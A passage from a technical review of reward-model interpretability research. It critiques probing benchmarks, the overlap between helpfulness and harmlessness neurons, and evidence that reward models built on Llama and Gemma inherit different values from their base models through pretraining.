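The strongest evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness share neurons comes from the combined models. Zeroing the neurons on both lists lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Zeroing neurons that appear on only one list never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice the size of either of the others, which isn't enough to explain the larger drop.

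Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the combined model and checked whether the two copies moved its accuracy in the same direction. They scored the same direction as 1 and opposite directions as −1. The average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with 0.38 for random neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tests, compared with 0.09 for random neurons.

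So the shared neurons carry different information in the two specialists, at least on harmlessness tests. The paper also attributes the combined model's lower accuracy to competition over these neurons. But the specialists already prefer opposite replies, so copying activity from important neurons in each would push the combined model in opposite directions even without competition. Showing that competition causes the drop in accuracy would require giving the two objectives separate neurons and checking whether accuracy recovers.

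### Six properties read from the last layer

MRMBench, a benchmark by Huo and colleagues, tests whether a linear probe can predict six properties of a reply from a frozen reward model's last layer. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer, in which people rated each reply on all five. The benchmark has an easy version with two labels per property and a hard version with three.

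The table shows accuracy on the easy version for a Llama chat model, a reward model built on it, and a small reward model.

| Property | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 90.9 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 71.1 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| Complexity | 89.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 |

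Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences, but capture all six properties at once only with difficulty. The last column suggests a problem, because RM-Gemma-2B's scores look like those of a probe that always guesses the same label. Its harmlessness score is 45.5% on the hard version, and 54.5 and 45.5 add up to exactly 100. Its helpfulness score is 71.7% on both versions, although one version has two labels and the other has three.

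If those are the scores for constant guessing, GPM-LLaMA beats guessing by a wide margin only on harmlessness, and does slightly worse than guessing on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Huo and colleagues describe the helpfulness labels as split about 42% to 58%, so for the guessing scores to be right, the test set would have to be less balanced than the whole dataset.

This also affects UltraRM-13B, whose helpfulness score of 74.5% looked like a large improvement on a chat model's 61.3%. UltraRM's scores for the last five properties nearly match RM-Gemma-2B's when shifted by one column. UltraRM's true helpfulness score may therefore be 71.7%, the same as always guessing one answer. The comparison with the chat model is weak evidence that reward training made helpfulness easier to read.

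Poor scores also don't show that the information is missing. Each probe was trained for one pass over 10,000 to 15,000 examples in batches of 128, so it got only about 80 to 115 updates, all at very low learning rates. A probe that starts from random weights might need many more, particularly if the hidden-state values are small. Training the probes longer and reporting the score for always guessing the same answer would make the benchmark much easier to interpret.

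The result is strong for harmlessness, at least. A linear probe can tell harmful replies from harmless ones about 91% of the time in GPM-LLaMA and about 80% of the time in the Llama chat model. The paper calls the chat models baselines but in one place describes them as also trained on preference data, so the difference may not be a clean comparison of models before and after preference training.

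Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and then trained a chatbot with each. For every property, accuracy on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with the chatbots' win rates. But more data and a larger base model could improve both accuracy and win rates, so the correlation doesn't show that a readable property makes a better chatbot.

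Huo and colleagues used inference-time probing, which measures how close a reply is to clusters of labelled replies, to filter replies during chatbot training. They discarded any reply that was far from every cluster. The resulting chatbot won 62.5% of comparisons with its starting version, against 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of replies at random. Each figure comes from a single training run. The filter probably helped because it removed unfamiliar replies, whose scores are less trustworthy. An encoder could identify such replies with little computation.

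### ArmoRM's labelled heads

ArmoRM gives a separate score for each of 19 named qualities, but these scores may not remove the need for probes. Each head is a linear readout fitted to ratings, so its name describes the labels it was fitted to. A safety head could reward refusals, as the harmless-only models do.

Nadaf provides some indirect evidence on whether ArmoRM separates the qualities better than Skywork. For each model and kind of pair, Nadaf listed the ten components with the most credit. Any two of Skywork's lists share at least nine components, while ArmoRM's share six to eight. The smaller overlap fits ArmoRM's design, though the comparison uses the average of its 19 heads, not any individual head.

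Nadaf also estimated a direction for each kind of pair from the hidden states of better and worse replies. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. So even in ArmoRM, some of the qualities have almost the same direction.

Labelled directions can also capture something other than what the label describes. Nadaf's directions for confidence and hedging should be roughly opposite, but both align positively with Skywork's reward head, with similarities of 0.26 and 0.25, and the same is true in ArmoRM. The example texts for both concepts may share some other feature, such as being longer or more polished than their comparison texts.

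A direct audit of the labelled heads would change one quality of a response at a time. For example, replacing a refusal of a dangerous request with an equally safe answer should leave a good safety head's score about the same. If the score dropped sharply, the head would be measuring refusal rather than safety.

### What a LoRA stage can add

An intermediate design is to tune a model with LoRA on preference pairs, freeze it, and fit a separate linear head for each quality. Accurate heads wouldn't show how much the pretrained network already represented, just as the success of Pan's DoRA specialists doesn't.

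The best evidence here on how much light tuning can change a probe's result comes from chatbots. Sinha and colleagues tuned three small decoders with rank-16 LoRA, using six preference-training methods, and fitted a preference probe at every layer before and after tuning. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for the original model and four of the methods, with the layer in brackets.

| Model | Before | PPO | DPO | GRPO | KTO |
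|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.4% (11) | 84.7% (11) | 80.3% (13) | 94.6% (13) | 95.8% (24) |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.0% (24) | 89.0% (22) | 84.7% (20) | 94.8% (20) | 97.0% (25) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6% (19) | 76.6% (18) | 76.7% (18) | 81.8% (19) | 92.2% (22) |

PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method, barely changed the probes' accuracy. DPO, which directly raises the probability of chosen replies, lowered accuracy in two of the models. The probes were much more accurate after GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt, and KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad. In Llama, the best layer was 11 before tuning and 24 after KTO.

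The KTO result should be interpreted cautiously because Sinha and colleagues probed each model on the version of the dataset that matched its training method, and the KTO version has separate replies rather than pairs. DPO and KTO used the same learning rate and LoRA correction size, so some of the difference between 80% and 96% may come from the test examples. The ten-point difference between GRPO and PPO in Llama is more convincing because both used the same version of the dataset.

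If light tuning can do this to a chatbot, it could also change where preference is easiest to read in an encoder. The heads would need to be compared, on the same test pairs, with identical heads on the encoder before the LoRA stage.

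## Values that reward models inherit from pretraining

Even a reward model unaffected by length and style could score replies by values its labellers don't share. Developers pretrain on far more text than any preference dataset contains, and light tuning changes only a small part of the network. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that values from pretraining carry over into the reward, though it covers only decoders.

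### Ranking every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which a researcher asks "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. Each reply is one token long, so length can't affect the ranking. The 2025 experiments included two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one starting from Llama and the other from Gemma. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model to variations of "Love".

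To measure such differences, the 2026 study used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It lists words for agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and for communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers gave 54 versions of the question to ten reward models with high RewardBench scores, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

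When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the group that favours a kind of word would be higher than a random rank from the other group about 61% of the time.

The lean towards agency is only relative. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers contained these numbers of words from each list:

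| Base model | Agency words | Communion words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| Gemma | 0 | 5 |

When the question was about the *worst* thing, the pattern reversed, and Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did. A reward model that just scored familiar words higher would favour the same words under both questions, so the scores must depend on what the question means.

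Christian and colleagues also tested five moral concerns from a second dictionary. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction under both questions, so they may reflect a preference for the words themselves more than a value.

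Model size may confound this comparison, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues took 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists and recorded the log probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave each one as an answer. They found the same split, including the reversal. They also found it in both models before instruction tuning, so the companies' chat training can't be its only source.

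They then turned the difference between the two language models into a reward. In its simplest form, RLHF reweights each reply's original probability by an exponential of its score, so working backwards from two models' probabilities gives the score that would turn the first model into the second:

r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

Here π₁(y|x) and π₂(y|x) are the probabilities that the two models give to reply y after prompt x. The number β only sets the scale, and c(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt, so neither affects the ranking.

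The raw ratio has a practical problem, which a made-up example shows. Let Gemma be the first model and Llama the second.

| Answer | Gemma's probability | Llama's probability | Log ratio | Weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Love | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| A junk token | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | almost 0 |

By the raw log ratio, the junk token is the best answer, although neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

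weighted log ratio = ½(π₁ + π₂) · (log π₂ − log π₁)

With the real probabilities, "Freedom" had the highest score among about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a Markdown formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion weights) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), which largely removes the concern that model size explains the result. The 21 results aren't independent, because they come from only ten models. The implicit reward is computed from the log probabilities, so it isn't separate evidence.

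The evidence shows that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in their values because of their base models. Those base models differ in architecture and vocabulary as well as in pretraining text, but the text is the most likely cause.

### How much preference data it takes

The direct test was to train new reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. These runs used rank-32 LoRA, so they are evidence about light fine-tuning.

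The gap between the two reward models, both trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model did the same for words like "families". But the rankings of agency and communion words levelled off about a third of the way through training, and the gap never closed. The levelling off came during the first of two passes over the data, so more passes over the same pairs would probably have made little difference.

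Christian and colleagues trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback, and found that it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. The source of the pairs mattered little. When they added reward models based on Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, 100,000 pairs weren't enough to close the gap.

The gap was still striking in Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But that team had used a penalty to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and the penalty may also preserve the base model's values.

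These runs don't show whether LoRA is responsible for the persistence, because they include no comparison with full fine-tuning. LoRA usually causes less forgetting, so full fine-tuning might need fewer pairs.

Low-rank fine-tuning can change a model's values when the training data address them directly. To validate their weighted measure, Christian and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA to train Gemma on 360 examples, which paired each of 36 versions of a question with each of ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Gemma then answered every held-out version with one of those words. This task is much easier to learn than anything in a preference dataset because the training data supply the exact answers. Still, the result suggests that ordinary preference pairs change these values slowly because few pairs bear on agency or communion.

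One-word answers are also unlike the replies that reward models normally score. Few labellers compared "Freedom" with "Love", so pretraining has unusual influence on the scores of such answers. The 2025 study found similar patterns in a search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but an ordinary reply contains much more for the reward model to score.

### DeBERTa before and after HH-RLHF

The closest evidence for an encoder comes from *SEAL*, in which Revel and colleagues compared OpenAssistant's large DeBERTa reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. They don't say whether this training updated all the weights, so we can't treat the results as evidence about light tuning specifically.

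They sorted the properties of replies into target features, which the training is meant to instil, and spoiler features, which a model may learn by accident. The targets were helpfulness and harmlessness. The 17 spoilers included eloquence, positive sentiment and talking as if human. They call the number of points that a feature adds to the score its "imprint" (β_k), and estimated it by fitting

r = α + Σ β_k t_k

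where t_k is 1 if GPT-4 judged that the text has feature k and 0 otherwise, and α is a constant for each prompt.

HH-RLHF training turned the imprint of harmlessness from negative to positive, and it also reduced the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The eloquence result depends heavily on which model does the labeling. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models label a sample, the labels largely matched GPT-4's for harmlessness but hardly at all for eloquence or sentiment. The division into targets and spoilers is also questionable, because the spoilers include insults and breaches of privacy, which many people would count as harm.

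Another of their measures, the reward shift, treats a pair's two scores as a point on a plane and records how far the point's angle changes during training. The measure is hard to interpret because adding 5 to both scores would move the point (1, 0.5) to (6, 5.5) and change its angle by 16 degrees without changing any preference.

"Alignment resistance" is the share of pairs in which the trained model still scores the rejected reply higher, which was 26%. The table divides all the pairs by what happened in training and shows how often GPT-4's choice matched the human label when it chose one reply over the other.

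| Ranking before → after | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong → right | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong → wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right → wrong | 8% | 47% |

The last row contains the pairs that the predecessor got right and the trained model got wrong, about a twelfth of the total. Two unrelated models with the same accuracies would produce more of these reversals, in about 15% of pairs. The 18% of pairs that both models got wrong is more interesting, since unrelated models would both be wrong on only about 11%.

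Revel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 and the reward model share a representation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the labellers' view, perhaps because of pretraining. They couldn't test this because they didn't have the pretraining data. Labelling errors explain about as well why GPT-4 often agrees with the reward model over the labels. If 20% of the labels were wrong, and the reward model and GPT-4 each identified the better reply 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, the reward model would disagree with 26% of the labels. GPT-4 would agree with the labels in 35% of those pairs and 88% of the other pairs, compared with actual averages of about 38% and 82%.

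The comparison also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the earlier reward training on other datasets, because the two versions share both.

In a final test, Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. If rewording made the chosen reply less positive, the odds that a correct ranking became wrong rose by a factor of 1.13, which would turn a 10% risk into about 11%. This effect is tiny compared with the same model's preference for long replies.

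### How identical labels can produce different values

*SEAL* shows that preference training can reverse how an encoder scores harm, while the Llama and Gemma experiments show that a difference in values can persist after training on tens of thousands of preference pairs. These results are compatible if training mostly changes the values that the labels cover. HH-RLHF has thousands of pairs about harm but hardly any about whether freedom matters more than love.

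Christian and colleagues leave open how the inheritance works, but a small example shows one possible way. Suppose two frozen encoders, A and B, each have a hidden state of two numbers. On average, harmless replies differ from harmful ones by (2, 1) in A and (2, −1) in B. In both, communion words differ from agency words by (0, 1). If the preference pairs concern only harm, the reward head's weights will end up roughly proportional to (2, 1) for A and (2, −1) for B.

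Both reward models rank the harm pairs correctly, but model A adds a point for communion over agency and model B subtracts one, although no labeller expressed an opinion about either. To correct this, the developer would need pairs in which harm and communion vary separately, not just more pairs of the same kind. A larger, more varied dataset is more likely to contain such pairs.

In this example, the scores reflect meaning, so tests for length or stock phrases wouldn't reveal the problem, and neither would accuracy on the labellers' own pairs. The moral direction in BERT shows that an encoder can represent some things as good and others as bad before any preference training. A developer who adds only a reward head is therefore also choosing those representations when choosing the encoder.

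Political opinions may enter rewards in a similar way. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models from Pythia decoders to prefer true statements to false ones. They removed the little political content they found in the training data, yet the models scored left-leaning statements higher than matched right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 cases. A simple model based only on short word sequences showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets, so style may explain the lean there, but its source in the other three is unknown.

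Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, but it isn't clear how much, if at all, that model's scores reflect opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the model's scores for a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a dog wanting a walk. Each scored highest about equally often.

### An equivalent test on encoders

The closest experiment on an encoder involves hate speech detection. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued RoBERTa's pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They then fine-tuned each copy on the same labelled examples with the same settings. The table shows how well the two Reddit versions detected hate speech aimed at different groups.

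| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| White people | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| Men | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The result for men doesn't fit the pattern, though it does for the two versions trained on news text. On one of the two hate-speech datasets, overall balanced accuracy was 88.8% for the left-leaning Reddit version and 88.3% for the right-leaning one, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice a difference. Because the versions had the same architecture and vocabulary, this design isolates the effect of the training text better than comparing Llama with Gemma does.

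Evidence from other classifiers is less clear. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing bias in a pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that improving the fine-tuning data is more promising. But simple changes to how often words occur together in that data had no effect on pretrained models.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run such a test on an encoder reward model. A researcher could continue pretraining two copies of ModernBERT, one on text that praises independence and achievement and the other on text that praises family and friendship. They would then train reward models from both copies on the same preference pairs, varying the training method (frozen encoder, LoRA or full fine-tuning), the number of pairs (1,000, 10,000 or 100,000) and the random seed. Finally, they would compare the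 models' scores for one-word answers, and for full replies that give the same advice but appeal to different values.

The log-probability step would also work, because ModernBERT can fill in blanks. Feng and colleagues measured RoBERTa's opinions this way, by checking whether it completed "I <MASK> with this statement" with words like "agree" or "disagree". DeBERTa-v3 would need another method, since it was pretrained to spot replaced words instead of filling in blanks.

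If the two reward models still differed after LoRA but not after full fine-tuning on the same pairs, the difference would have survived because the tuning was light. The researcher could then add pairs in which labellers consistently chose independence over family, or the reverse, and count how many were needed before both models followed the labels.
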